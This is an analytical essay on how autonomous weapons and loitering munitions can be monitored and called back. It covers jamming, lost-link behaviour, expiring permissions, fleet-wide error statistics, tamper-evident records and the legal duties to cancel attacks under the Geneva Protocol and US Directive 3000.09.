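Better connections do not prevent every friendly-fire incident. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s from its own carrier group in the Red Sea, hitting one and forcing its crew to eject. The Navy's investigators called the incident entirely avoidable and blamed established patterns of miscommunication and oversights, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. The captain poorly understood the situation, and the team responsible for keeping the captain informed could not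 help. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that Houthi drones and missiles had attacked earlier than the crew expected.

Patriot was suspected again in 2026 after a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait. But New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* notes that some anonymous sources blame a Kuwaiti fighter jet, so we can't yet tell from this case whether the armed forces have fixed the weaknesses of 2003.

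### What outside observers miss

An outside observer can see what a weapon does but usually cannot tell why. For example, a munition's software might have learned to recognise radar trucks by the bare earth on which they usually park. An attack on a real radar truck would look correct on every outside sensor, even though the same software might attack a tractor on bare earth. The munition could transmit telemetry on how it selected the target, but the observer would have no independent way to check it.

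Brief events are also difficult to catch. A radar that updates every four seconds can miss a change of direction that lasts two. If the munition selects a new target three seconds before impact, a command that takes five seconds to work will arrive too late even if the observer notices immediately. (These are illustrations too.)

Sensors have physical limits as well. Over flat ground in normal atmospheric conditions, a radar can detect an object out to a distance of about

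d = 4.12 (√h<sub>1</sub> + √h<sub>2</sub>)

where d is in kilometres and h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> are the heights of the radar and the object in metres. For a radar antenna ten metres above the ground, a munition 40 kilometres away disappears when it drops below about 43 metres. At 80 kilometres it disappears below about 264 metres, so the radar loses it for the last four seconds or so of a steep dive at 60 m/s. An observation aircraft can see further, but it may not survive near enemy air defences.

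*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) explains that turbulent air and coastal terrain can make a ship's radar show objects that do not exist or miss real ones, even within its range.

Underwater weapons are even harder to observe. CAPTOR, an American mine from the Cold War, lay anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Nobody supervised it after activation. CNAS nevertheless considers the risk of an unintended attack extremely low, because there were no civilian submarines, the mine did not attack surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

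Finally, an observer's data may contain the same error as the platform's. If an intelligence officer enters the wrong coordinates for the radar truck, both the munition and the crew tracking it by radar will use them. The crew will then conclude that the munition is on course, even as it flies towards a house.

Correct data can also become attached to the wrong object. This may have happened when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. In a reconstruction that Ding describes, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number to one that another American ship had entered. The old number, 4474, then belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about track 4474 would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. Ding also gives a simpler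 explanation, that the crew mistook falling distance readings for altitude. An alert when the track number changed could have prevented the first mistake, and a display of whether the aircraft was climbing or descending could have prevented the second.

### Where the on-board monitor has the better view

The platform has the best data about its own equipment. An on-board monitor can measure a falling battery voltage or a weakening motor before the flight path changes, whereas a radar can detect the fault only from its effect on the flight. The on-board monitor can also respond to a fault that lasts a fraction of a second, and it goes wherever the weapon goes.

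The munition may have the best view of the target just before impact. For example, if each pixel of a camera covers 0.5 milliradians, it covers 10 centimetres at a distance of 200 metres and 2.5 metres at five kilometres. A child 1.2 metres tall beside the target would be 12 pixels high in the munition's image at 200 metres, but about half a pixel high in the image from an observation drone five kilometres away with the same camera. A telephoto lens would give the drone a closer view of a smaller area. At 40 m/s, the munition covers its last 200 metres in five seconds, so there is hardly time to send the picture to an operator and wait for an answer. An on-board rule that aborts the attack when the camera detects a person could work in time, if the software can recognise people reliably from above.

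The table compares the two kinds of monitor, assuming that the link works and that outside sensors cover the area.

| Failure | On-board monitor | Off-board monitor | What the outside observer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False position | May detect a sudden jump, but probably misses a slow drift | Likely to detect it | An independent track and the mission boundary |
| Wrong target | Unlikely to detect it from the same image | May detect it with a different kind of sensor | The selected target's location, and video or radio data |
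| Civilians near the target | May detect them in the last seconds | Likely to detect them earlier if someone is watching | A live view of the surroundings |
| Surrender or new order | Very unlikely to detect it | Likely to know | Reports from troops and current orders |
| Harmful interaction | Unlikely to detect it | Likely to detect it with data on the whole group | Tracks and selected targets of all vehicles |
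| Missing reports | May detect a fault in the transmitter | Likely to notice, but may not know the cause | A reporting schedule and an independent track |
| Low battery or weak motor | Likely to detect it early | Detects it late, unless telemetry reports it | Telemetry |
| Fault lasting less than a second | Likely to detect it if a check covers it | Unlikely to detect it | Very frequent measurements |
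| Right target for the wrong reason | Unlikely to detect it | Unlikely to detect it | Tests in varied conditions before use |

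## Monitoring when the link is slow, jammed or lost

An outside observer who detects a failure can stop the weapon only through a link. Armed forces can fairly object that they want autonomy largely because links fail. An enemy can jam them, distance slows them, and a weapon that transmits can reveal its position. A rule requiring outside monitoring would therefore be hardest to meet in the conditions that make autonomy attractive.

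### Why jamming leads to autonomy

The war in Ukraine supports this objection. A pilot steers a small first-person-view drone by its video feed, so the drone usually misses or crashes when jamming cuts the link. Wilson and Donnelly's *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare* describes a common remedy. The pilot flies close to the target and draws a box around it on the screen, and software on the drone then completes the attack without satellite navigation or a video link.

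Autonomous navigation over the last 100 to 1,000 metres of a drone's flight raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about seven drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. Some of this gain comes from the software making up for unskilled pilots rather than from resistance to jamming, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote that report, estimated that Ukraine's military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, up from 0.5%, Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

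Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense, because a person selects the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that all systems now in use keep significant human involvement (El HuffPost, *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*). At 20 m/s, for example, a drone covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres in 5 to 50 seconds, so the pilot's decision is still fairly recent at impact.

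On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that the drones had no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian experts believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place, where it picks its final target, such as a propane tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone that killed the civilians failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

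This account relies on Ukrainian officials and investigators, and the wreckage they showed the reporters came from other drones. A person had also chosen the gas station, so a monitor who answered to the same commanders would probably not have objected to the attack. But a drone without an antenna cannot receive an abort command, even if an observer sees a reason to send one.

Jamming can also favour the weapons that are hardest to supervise. In December 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, described two layers of jamming over Kyiv, one that blocks the satellite navigation of Russia's Shahed attack drones and another that blocks their radio control. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Beskrestnov says the remaining drones rely on autonomous guidance and hit the city practically "at random".

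### Links that still work

The objection does not apply to every mission. According to *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026), Ukrainian crews fly the Zozulia, a heavy one-way attack drone, by satellite internet from a control room that can be anywhere in the country. The Ukrainian and Russian armies also use small drones that unreel an optical fibre as they fly. Video and commands travel through the fibre, so radio jamming does not affect them and the drone can fly without emitting radio signals. However, the spool adds weight, the length of the fibre limits the drone's range, and the fibre can snag or break. Fibre suits a pilot attacking a known target better than a munition that circles over a large area for an hour.

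Satellite links can fail too. Zhluktenko explains that a steep dive or sharp manoeuvre can turn a drone's antenna away from the satellite. Speed can also cut the connection. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Fast-Moving Drones Face Starlink Shutdowns at 130–161 km/h, Zelenskyy Warns* reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky warned of shutdowns at those speeds in October 2026. According to tv3.lt's *„Dronas gali atsirasti iš niekur*, he said the following month that Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite service, stopped working above 161 km/h, and he called the restrictions systematic.

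The loitering munition in the opening example cruises at 40 m/s (144 km/h) and reaches 60 m/s (216 km/h) in a dive. A link that cuts off at 161 km/h would fail during the dive, when an abort command matters most. A buyer should therefore ask how the link performs at attack speed and who other than an enemy could switch it off.

### The time condition

Even a working link may be too slow. An outside monitor can prevent an attack only if

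t<sub>sense</sub> + t<sub>send</sub> + t<sub>decide</sub> + t<sub>return</sub> + t<sub>abort</sub> < t<sub>left</sub>

The terms on the left are the times needed to detect the problem, send the report, decide, send a command back and break off the attack. The term on the right is the time between the first visible sign of the problem and the moment the effect becomes irreversible.

Suppose that detection takes two seconds, the report one, the decision four, the command one and the abort manoeuvre two, for a total of ten seconds. If the munition takes twelve seconds to dive on the wrong target, the observer can stop it with two seconds to spare. But a radar that updates every four seconds may take four seconds instead of two to detect the dive, which would use up that margin.

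Now apply the same chain to a gun that engages within three seconds of detecting a target. The abort comes seven seconds too late. Even a computer that decided instantly would only shorten the chain to six seconds. An outside monitor cannot prevent this gun's first mistake, though it may stop the gun before it fires at a second aircraft. (The figures in both cases are illustrations.)

Distance matters most under water, where radio barely penetrates and vehicles communicate by sound. Sound travels at about 1.5 kilometres a second in seawater, so a report from a torpedo 15 kilometres away takes ten seconds to arrive, and the reply takes another ten.

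Designers could also give the observer more time by having the munition report its selected target while still circling, then wait 30 seconds before diving. The ten-second chain would then have 42 seconds instead of 12. But a truck driving at 15 m/s can move 450 metres during the wait, and the enemy may be able to locate the munition from its transmission.

### What the weapon does when the link drops

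Lost-link behaviour is what the platform's programming makes it do when communication stops. American Predator and Reaper drones circle or return to base until the link comes back, as Scherer (2016), in *Who’s to Blame (Part 2)*, explains. That works for a reusable aircraft with plenty of fuel, but a loitering munition has less attractive options:

- Circling keeps the munition available, but it burns fuel and gives air defences more time to shoot.
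- Returning brings a live warhead back towards friendly troops. It also requires a correct position, and Russian jamming often blocks satellite navigation along with the command link.
- Diving into empty ground ends the danger only if the ground is still empty.
- Continuing the mission saves the attack but leaves nobody able to stop it.

The first three options give the enemy a cheap defence. If every munition turns away when it loses contact, a jammer protects a radar site as well as a missile battery would. This is the main reason armies want weapons that continue their mission after losing contact.

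One compromise is to let a munition that loses its link finish its dive on a target that a person has approved, but not select a new one. The US directive on autonomous weapons also has a clause on lost communications. The compromise would preserve most of the benefit of target lock in Ukraine, where pilots typically lose the signal shortly before impact. It would not help an army that wants its munitions to search for hidden targets deep inside jammed territory.

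As with missing reports, the munition should wait for several gaps in a row before it treats the link as lost.

### Permission that expires

Time-limited permission is authority to engage that expires unless someone outside the platform renews it. An observer who sees something wrong can withhold the next renewal. The permission expires even if the enemy jams every frequency, because jamming blocks renewals too.

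The length of the permission limits how far the munition can travel without supervision while it still has authority to attack. At 30 m/s, a 60-second permission gives

d = v × T = 30 m/s × 60 s = 1,800 m = 1.8 km

where v is the speed over the ground and T is the length of the permission. The munition must then be inside a circle of about ten square kilometres around the place where it received its last renewal. With a permission of one hour, it could fly 108 kilometres. A tailwind of 10 m/s would extend the 1.8 kilometres to 2.4.

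This limit has an advantage over a geofence because it does not depend on the munition's calculated position. A munition sent in the wrong direction by false navigation signals still cannot travel more than 1.8 kilometres in a minute at that speed.

Short permissions sometimes expire by accident. Suppose the control station sends a renewal every ten seconds and interference destroys half of them at random. (The figures are again an illustration.)

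| Length of permission | Distance at 30 m/s | Chance of losing every renewal in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.6 km | 25% |
| 60 seconds | 1.8 km | 1.6% |
| 120 seconds | 3.6 km | 0.02% |

Deliberate jamming is not random, however. An enemy who blocks every message for a minute disarms a munition whose permission lasts 60 seconds, so the army again gives up some attacks to keep control.

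A munition should not start a twelve-second dive with five seconds of permission left, so it could check beforehand that the remaining time covers the whole dive. Once the dive had begun, withholding a renewal would then not stop it, and only an abort command could. Time-limited permission therefore limits how long a weapon can keep searching without supervision, but it does not replace the abort command.

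Renewal also has to depend on a check of what the munition is doing. If a computer renews permission without that check, the renewal shows only that the link works. An operator with only telemetry would keep renewing the stray munition's permission, so the check needs an independent track of the munition's position. With 20 munitions and 60-second permissions, an operator would have to approve a renewal every three seconds, so software would have to do the routine checks and refer only doubtful cases to a person.

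The munition can receive renewals without transmitting anything that would reveal it. A transmitter far behind the front can broadcast them.

### False commands

An enemy may attack a command link, most obviously by jamming it. Wilson and Donnelly also describe attackers who use machine learning to imitate navigation and communication signals. They consider such imitation harder to detect than brute-force jamming.

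Digital signatures do not stop an intruder in the control station, but designers can reduce the damage by limiting what the link can do. If the link can only stop the munition or renew its permission within limits set before launch, a false command to stop ends one mission. A link that can also assign new targets could let an intruder turn the weapon against friendly troops.

Renewals need serial numbers so that an enemy cannot record one and replay it later. The timer needs protection too. Navigation satellites supply time as well as position, so false signals might slow a clock that depends on them and extend a permission past its expiry. A separate timer on the munition that only counts seconds would avoid this.

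A drone without an antenna has none of these weaknesses, but an enemy can still deceive its camera. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

### Help from nearby vehicles and passive sensors

A second aircraft flying near the munition can observe it and relay commands. Over open ground, radio power falls with the square of the distance. For example, a relay two kilometres away would deliver about 400 times as much power as an equally strong transmitter 40 kilometres away, so jamming its signal would take a much stronger or closer jammer. Moroziuk (2026) reports in *'Very difficult to defeat'* that Russia already uses mesh networks, in which vehicles pass messages to one another, for precise strikes on Kyiv.

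However, the relay costs money, and the enemy can shoot it down or use its transmissions to locate the group. It also needs its own link to a commander if a person is to make the decision. If it loses this link, it can still warn the munition about a collision or a false position, but it cannot pass on news of a ceasefire.

Passive tracking needs no transmission from the weapon. Cameras can follow its shape or heat, and microphones can follow its engine noise. Ukraine uses acoustic sensors against Russian drones, but Beskrestnov says that Russian jet-powered drones now switch off their engines before they strike and sometimes approach very low to avoid radar. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, assesses that the silent approach may let them evade some acoustic sensors (reported in Vivdych, 2026, *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*). A friendly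 munition that used the same methods to survive would be just as hard for its own side to follow.

Sound is also slow. It takes about 15 seconds to travel five kilometres, and in that time a munition flying at 40 m/s moves almost 600 metres. Microphones can show that a munition has strayed far from its area, but they are little use for stopping a twelve-second dive.

Passive sensors work well with time-limited permission. The observers track the silent munition, and the transmitter broadcasts renewals only while the track stays within the mission limits. If the observers lose the track, the renewals stop. Observers who cannot stop the munition can at least warn people in its path and tell the commander not to launch another.

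### Smaller areas and shorter missions

When supervision is weak, a commander can reduce the weapon's opportunities for error by giving it a smaller area and less time. Reducing the square it operates in from ten kilometres on a side to five, and the mission from an hour to 15 minutes, cuts the product of area and time from 100 square-kilometre-hours to 6.25. If civilian vehicles are spread evenly and arrive at a steady rate, the weapon will also encounter far fewer of them.

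An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* similarly argues that the operator should guide a drone to the target area before letting it search, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself may develop an error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. This keeps the unsupervised part of the flight short but requires a link for most of the journey.

Under tighter limits, the army can hit fewer targets. A mobile radar can leave a five-kilometre square much sooner than a ten-kilometre one, and the commander needs fresher intelligence to choose the right square. The 320-metre safety margin also takes up almost a quarter of the smaller square, compared with an eighth of the larger one.

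### Decisions made before the mission

Tighter limits are one form of what Scherer calls direction, which means specifying a weapon's behaviour in advance. Scherer argues that strong direction can reduce the need for monitoring. For example, a missile with a fixed target, time and method of attack leaves few decisions open. A commander using a munition that searches for its own target needs a way to settle many more decisions beforehand.

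Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" for periods when humans cannot intervene. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. Devitt wants commanders to work through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. The simulation would slow down events too fast for a person to follow and speed up those that are too slow. The commander would then authorise particular actions under particular conditions and accept responsibility for them.

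The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the expected terrain and weather, the permitted missions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the safety procedures and who is responsible for what. Devitt leaves the exact limits to each state. For the loitering munition, they might include these instructions:

- If the link has been down for a minute, start no new attack.
- Break off if the camera detects a person within 50 metres of the target.
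- If the satellite and inertial positions differ by more than 500 metres, stop searching and fly on a fixed heading towards a safe area.

Such a directive can replace the decision step of outside monitoring but not the observation step, because the munition still has to detect the person or the navigation error with its own sensors. Requiring a high confidence score would not solve this. In Devitt's example, a sensor identifies cardboard cut-outs as an enemy truck with 95% confidence.

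Medicine also gives reasons for caution. Devitt cites extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and no conversation can cover every possibility. Devitt responds that a machine, unlike a patient, can be limited to a few well-understood functions and will not change its mind. Limiting its functions is a good argument for narrow missions, but its inability to change its mind is less reassuring, since a soldier who sees refugees arrive beside a target ought to reconsider.

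How well the commander is informed matters as much as the wording. Misleading or incomplete information can undermine a medical directive. Devitt applies the same principle to commanders, who cannot take full moral responsibility for a weapon if their staff withheld relevant facts about it. A signature on a long document would therefore be poor evidence of control unless the commander had seen in simulation how the weapon fails.

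Advance directives work best where little is likely to change after launch. Devitt's less controversial examples include a torpedo sent to disable a ship and a robot that searches tunnels for trapped miners. Advance directives are also valuable for the gun that engages in three seconds, because a human decision made during the engagement would arrive too late. For a munition over a populated area, the directive should expire based on how quickly the commander's information goes out of date. If civilian traffic could change the situation within 15 minutes, an hour's authority to attack is too long, even if the commander prepared the directive carefully.

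## Records kept off the platform and errors that show only across a fleet

A loitering munition that explodes destroys its own log. Investigators then have only what it transmitted beforehand and what people and sensors elsewhere observed. If it kept radio silence, they have only the outside observations. As a compromise, the munition could send a short burst of data just before it dives. At one megabit per second, for example, a 100-kilobyte image takes less than a second to send, although a jammer may still block the transmission.

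Drones that return can bring back their logs. But a drone that goes badly wrong is less likely to return, and if someone has tampered with it, its log may be false.

### What investigators need

Investigators can ask a soldier who fired a rifle what the target was. The user of an autonomous weapon often cannot answer that question because the user did not choose the specific target, as the International Committee of the Red Cross points out in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Investigators therefore need a record kept off the platform to find out what the weapon was aiming at.

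| Entry in the record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Software version | Which program made the decision, and which other weapons run it |
| Mission limits | What the commander authorised, including later changes |
| Inputs | What data the sensors gave the software |
| Target identification | Which object the weapon selected, and what it classified the object as |
| Commands | What people ordered, and whether the orders arrived |
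| Times | The order of events, if all the clocks agree |
| Independent track | Where the weapon really was |

In the opening example, only the radar track would show investigators that the munition had left its square.

The software version and the inputs are most useful together, because engineers can then run the same program on the same images and see whether it repeats the mistake. This is harder if the weapon keeps learning after launch, since its software may have changed by the time of the strike. Some states have said they would never use weapons that learn in this way, according to a SIPRI report on responsibility for autonomous weapons (SIPRI, 2022).

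Davit Khachatryan argues that armed forces need tamper-resistant records of every input and decision. A munition sending video at ten megabits per second would transmit 4.5 gigabytes in an hour, so in practice the outside record will hold only a selection. Designers should choose that selection before launch, based on what an investigation would need. It should include checks that the weapon passed, because if a log contains only faults, the absence of a fault could mean either that the equipment worked or that nobody tested it. The missing fault report on Tornado ZG710 left the same doubt.

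### The duty to investigate

States must investigate war crimes that their nationals or armed forces have allegedly committed and, where appropriate, prosecute the suspects. The ICRC's *Penal Repression of Serious Violations of International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out this rule of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. Commanders are also criminally responsible for their subordinates' war crimes if they fail to take adequate measures to prevent or punish them.

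The factsheet does not mention weapon logs, but a state can hardly investigate a strike that left no evidence. The University of Queensland's *Holding autonomy to account* (2021) concludes that, to meet its duty to investigate, a state must assess whether an autonomous weapon can create records and to what technical standard. The article does not settle whether the records must support a criminal investigation or only show who set the weapon in motion. A signed launch order might be enough for the second purpose, but a criminal investigation could need every entry in the table.

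The records also have to last for decades, because no statute of limitations applies to war crimes and a prosecutor may ask about a strike long after it happened. To reproduce the weapon's decision, engineers would then need the old software and a computer that can still run it.

Whether a person is guilty depends largely on what they knew. SIPRI explains that people cannot be criminally responsible for behaviour they could not foresee, but may be responsible in some cases if testing or training should have revealed the danger. Investigators therefore need to know what the commander had read and heard about the weapon. If its manual ruled out use in towns and the commander launched it into one anyway, this could help prove intent or knowledge.

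According to Just Security's *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law*, states have no detailed and agreed international standard for these investigations. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) discusses a political declaration, endorsed by 54 states at the time, that asks states to develop military AI with methods, data sources and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit. The measure is useful for finding out how a weapon was built, but it does not mention a record of each engagement, and the declaration is not binding.

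### Errors that no single platform reveals

Records are also useful when nobody suspects a crime. SIPRI warns that designers may misjudge how often a complex weapon will fail, and that some kinds of failure can stay hidden. Pooling records from a whole fleet is a way to test the designers' estimated failure rate.

Suppose an army has 40 reusable armed drones of one type, and tests before purchase suggested that they misidentify 1% of their targets. (All numbers from here to the end of the next part are illustrations.) Each drone makes 25 engagements, or 1,000 in total, so the army should expect about 10 errors. Analysts find 22. If errors occur independently, the number of errors roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 22 or more is

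P(X ≥ 22) = 1 − Σ<sub>k=0</sub><sup>21</sup> e<sup>−10</sup> 10<sup>k</sup> / k! ≈ 0.0007

or about 1 in 1,400. The analysts have good reason to think that the true error rate is above 1%.

None of the 40 crews could have noticed this from its own drone alone. At least 18 of the drones made no errors, and most of the others probably made one. A crew whose drone made two could not rule out chance, because even with a true error rate of 1%, about one drone in 40 would make two or more. A single loitering munition provides even less evidence of its error rate, because it makes only one engagement.

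The next table shows how much data the army needs to detect that the error rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. The army sets the alarm threshold so that, if the rate were still 1%, the number of errors would reach it less than 1% of the time.

| Engagements | Errors expected at 1% | Errors that raise an alarm | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 3 | 1% |
| 200 | 2 | 7 | 11% |
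| 1,000 | 10 | 19 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 32 | 91% |

Even after 1,000 engagements, the army has a 38% chance of missing a doubled error rate. Small armed forces may never collect enough data by themselves, so they have a reason to share it with allies who use the same weapon.

The calculation is less convincing if errors occur in groups. For example, the drones might attack in pairs and share one target report, so that both make the same mistake. The 22 errors would then be 11 independent mistakes, where the army expected 5. The chance of 11 or more is about 0.014, roughly 20 times the earlier figure.

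Pooled records can also help find the cause. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 engagements took place at dusk and produced 14 of the 22 errors, while the other 800 produced eight. The army would have expected two errors at dusk and eight at other times, so it should probably stop using the drones at dusk until engineers have found the fault. Analysts who compare enough times of day, places and software versions will eventually find a cluster that arose by chance, so they should check a suspected cause with new tests.

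### Someone has to find the errors

The calculation requires knowing which engagements were errors. The drones' logs do not show this, because the software recorded every target as a correct match. An analyst needs other evidence, such as video from a second aircraft, photographs of the wreckage or reports from people nearby, and there may be none behind enemy lines.

Missing evidence can make a bad weapon look normal. If there are 22 errors and analysts recognise only half of them, they will count 11, which is close to the expected 10. The expected rate probably came from a test range, where the staff knew what every target was, so comparing it with a count from combat is likely to make the weapon look better than it is.

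Better investigation can make a weapon seem less reliable than before. If an army found half of the errors last year and finds all of them this year, its recorded error rate will double even though the weapon has not changed. Complaints also distort the count, because a strike on a bus in a city attracts more attention than one on an abandoned truck in a field.

A partial remedy is to choose some engagements at random and investigate them all equally thoroughly, whether or not anyone has complained. This is slow, because at an error rate of 1%, analysts would have to examine an average of 100 engagements to find one error.

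Armed forces may also have a reason not to look for these errors. A commander who has seen fleet records showing that the drones make twice as many errors as expected can no longer call the next error unforeseeable. The people who would be held responsible for the errors should therefore not be the ones who count them.

### Accreditation that can be withdrawn

Counting errors helps only if somebody can act on the result. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues propose a procedure for this, based on how Britain's Royal Navy manages risk. The navy separately approves equipment as "safe to operate" and its trained users as able to "operate safely". Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2025) give the example of a handgun in *Operating itself safely*. The gun has certificates for its design and maintenance, and a qualified soldier decides when to pull the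 trigger. If software in the weapon makes that decision, neither approval covers it, so the researchers propose a third, "safe to operate itself safely".

A new weapon would first receive only interim accreditation, for a specific environment. The navy would monitor it live in service, analyse the data it returned and use the results to update the assurance work, particularly the earlier step in which planners map the weapon's requirements and operating environment. Full accreditation would follow only after extensive and consistently safe use, and the navy could withdraw it at any time.

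This makes sense because nobody can test a weapon in every situation it may meet. Spayne and colleagues accept that full assurance is therefore unattainable, and think trust has to come from repeated satisfactory performance, much as it does with people. If an approval lasted for the life of the weapon, it would not reflect anything the navy learned after buying it.

The conference paper does not specify how many engagements full accreditation would require, or how many errors would end it. A rough calculation suggests that accreditation would require many engagements. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the navy would need about 300 in a row without an error, which might take many years in peacetime.

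The feedback could also make the record it depends on less useful as evidence. The proposal includes sending live data to the people who prepare the training data, so that they can adapt the weapon to its environment, but retraining changes the software. Three hundred good engagements with the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one, so the navy would have to decide after each update how much of the record still applies.

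The paper describes its recommendations as preliminary conclusions from a doctoral project. They draw on a literature review and 20 interviews with people from the Ministry of Defence and industry, most of whom confused automated systems with autonomous ones. Spayne is a Royal Navy weapon engineer, and the navy funded the research. The project's web page, Cranfield University's *Safe to operate itself safely*, describes workshop tests planned before a final version. Interviews and workshops can show whether the proposed procedure seems workable to the people who would use it, but not whether it would catch a bad weapon in time.

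The researchers are not promoting autonomous weapons, either. They think it is not currently viable to buy systems meant to be autonomous as a rule.

### Sealed records as evidence for a treaty

So far, the state that uses the weapon also keeps the records, and other states would have little reason to trust those records. This would be a serious problem for a treaty that required a human decision before every attack, because the same drone can attack with or without that decision, depending on its software. Inspecting the drone in its hangar would not show how the state had used it.

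The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann addressed this problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They proposed that states keep protected records of each engagement as evidence that a person was in control, and use cryptography to make later changes detectable. The usual tool for this is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel of a video gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work out the video from its hash. A scheme of this kind could work as follows:

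1. After an engagement, the armed force stores the sensor data, the operator's command and the times in a sealed file.
2. It sends only the file's hash to an international body, which notes the date.
3. If another state later alleges a violation, inspectors ask to see the file.
4. They calculate its hash again. If the two match, nobody has changed the file since the first hash arrived.

Armed forces will object that the files contain secrets, such as how well their sensors work and how they choose targets. The hash protects these secrets until somebody asks to see a file. A state could limit what it reveals at that point by sealing the operator's command separately from the video and opening only the part that inspectors need. An enemy could also count the hashes to learn how many attacks a state had made, but the state could combine a day's hashes into one.

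Tampering is the more serious objection. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed, but not that it was true when it was created. A state could program its drones to record a human approval that nobody gave, and the hash would still match. It could also send no hash for an illegal attack, and blame jamming if anyone asked for the record.

Random inspections would help catch some kinds of cheating. If 5% of the files contained no human decision, inspectors who opened 60 files at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would miss engagements that the state had left out and false approvals that looked genuine. To detect those, they would need evidence that the state did not control, such as another country's radar track, satellite images or wreckage with no antenna.

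## What current rules require of monitoring

The rules that apply to monitoring autonomous weapons come from the general law of armed conflict, armed forces' own policies, and principles agreed among allies. No treaty has a monitoring rule written for these weapons, and none obliges states to keep sealed records of autonomous attacks. Most of the rules that apply require someone or something to notice when an attack is going wrong and stop it. They usually don't specify how to do this, including where the monitor should be, and none clearly requires independent observation.

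### The duty to cancel an attack

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, binds more than 170 states. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

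The article does not specify to whom this must become apparent, or how. An army that stops watching a munition after launch will rarely learn anything that triggers the duty to cancel, so a narrow reading would give it a reason not to watch. A better reading also applies the article's general duty of constant care to spare civilians, which requires an army to watch its weapon when feasible.

A reasonable objection is that gunners cannot recall an artillery shell, yet nobody thinks shells are unlawful for that reason. But the comparison gets weaker the longer a loitering munition flies. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, so the gunners' information is almost as fresh at impact as when they fired, while a loitering munition may attack an hour after launch.

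When Britain joined the protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones, and that the duty to cancel applies only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to do so. The radar crew in the opening example has no authority over the munition, and if the munition had no receiver, nobody would have the practical possibility of cancelling. Jamming is a good excuse under this reading. It is less clear that an army can excuse itself by citing its own earlier decision to buy a weapon it cannot call back.

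Article 36 applies to that decision. It requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The protocol prescribes no method for this legal review, and states don't have to publish the result. The reference to circumstances is useful for monitoring because a reviewer could approve the munition only for areas where friendly radar can follow it. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

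### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09 is more specific. It requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time frame and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before it continues.

This is the closest the directive comes to a monitoring rule. It suggests an on-board monitor, since the weapon has to respond when it reaches a limit. A weapon that has lost contact cannot get further input from the operator, so it can only end the engagement. The rule does not require anyone outside the platform to check the weapon's position. In the opening example, the software calculated that the munition was inside its square, so a mechanism built to satisfy this rule would not have stopped it.

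Two other requirements in the directive might have addressed the risk of false navigation signals. The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and its design must minimise the probability and consequences of failure. False navigation signals are an obvious countermeasure to test. A designer could deal with them by adding a camera that matches the ground to a map, using an outside radar and an abort link, or restricting the munition to flights so short that a false position matters little. The directive leaves this choice to the designer and the reviewers. It also requires new tests when the system changes, including through machine learning.

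The directive's clearest rule on lost communications applies to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. If the link fails, such a weapon must not select new targets by itself. The rule does not cover fully autonomous weapons, which are designed to select targets without an operator.

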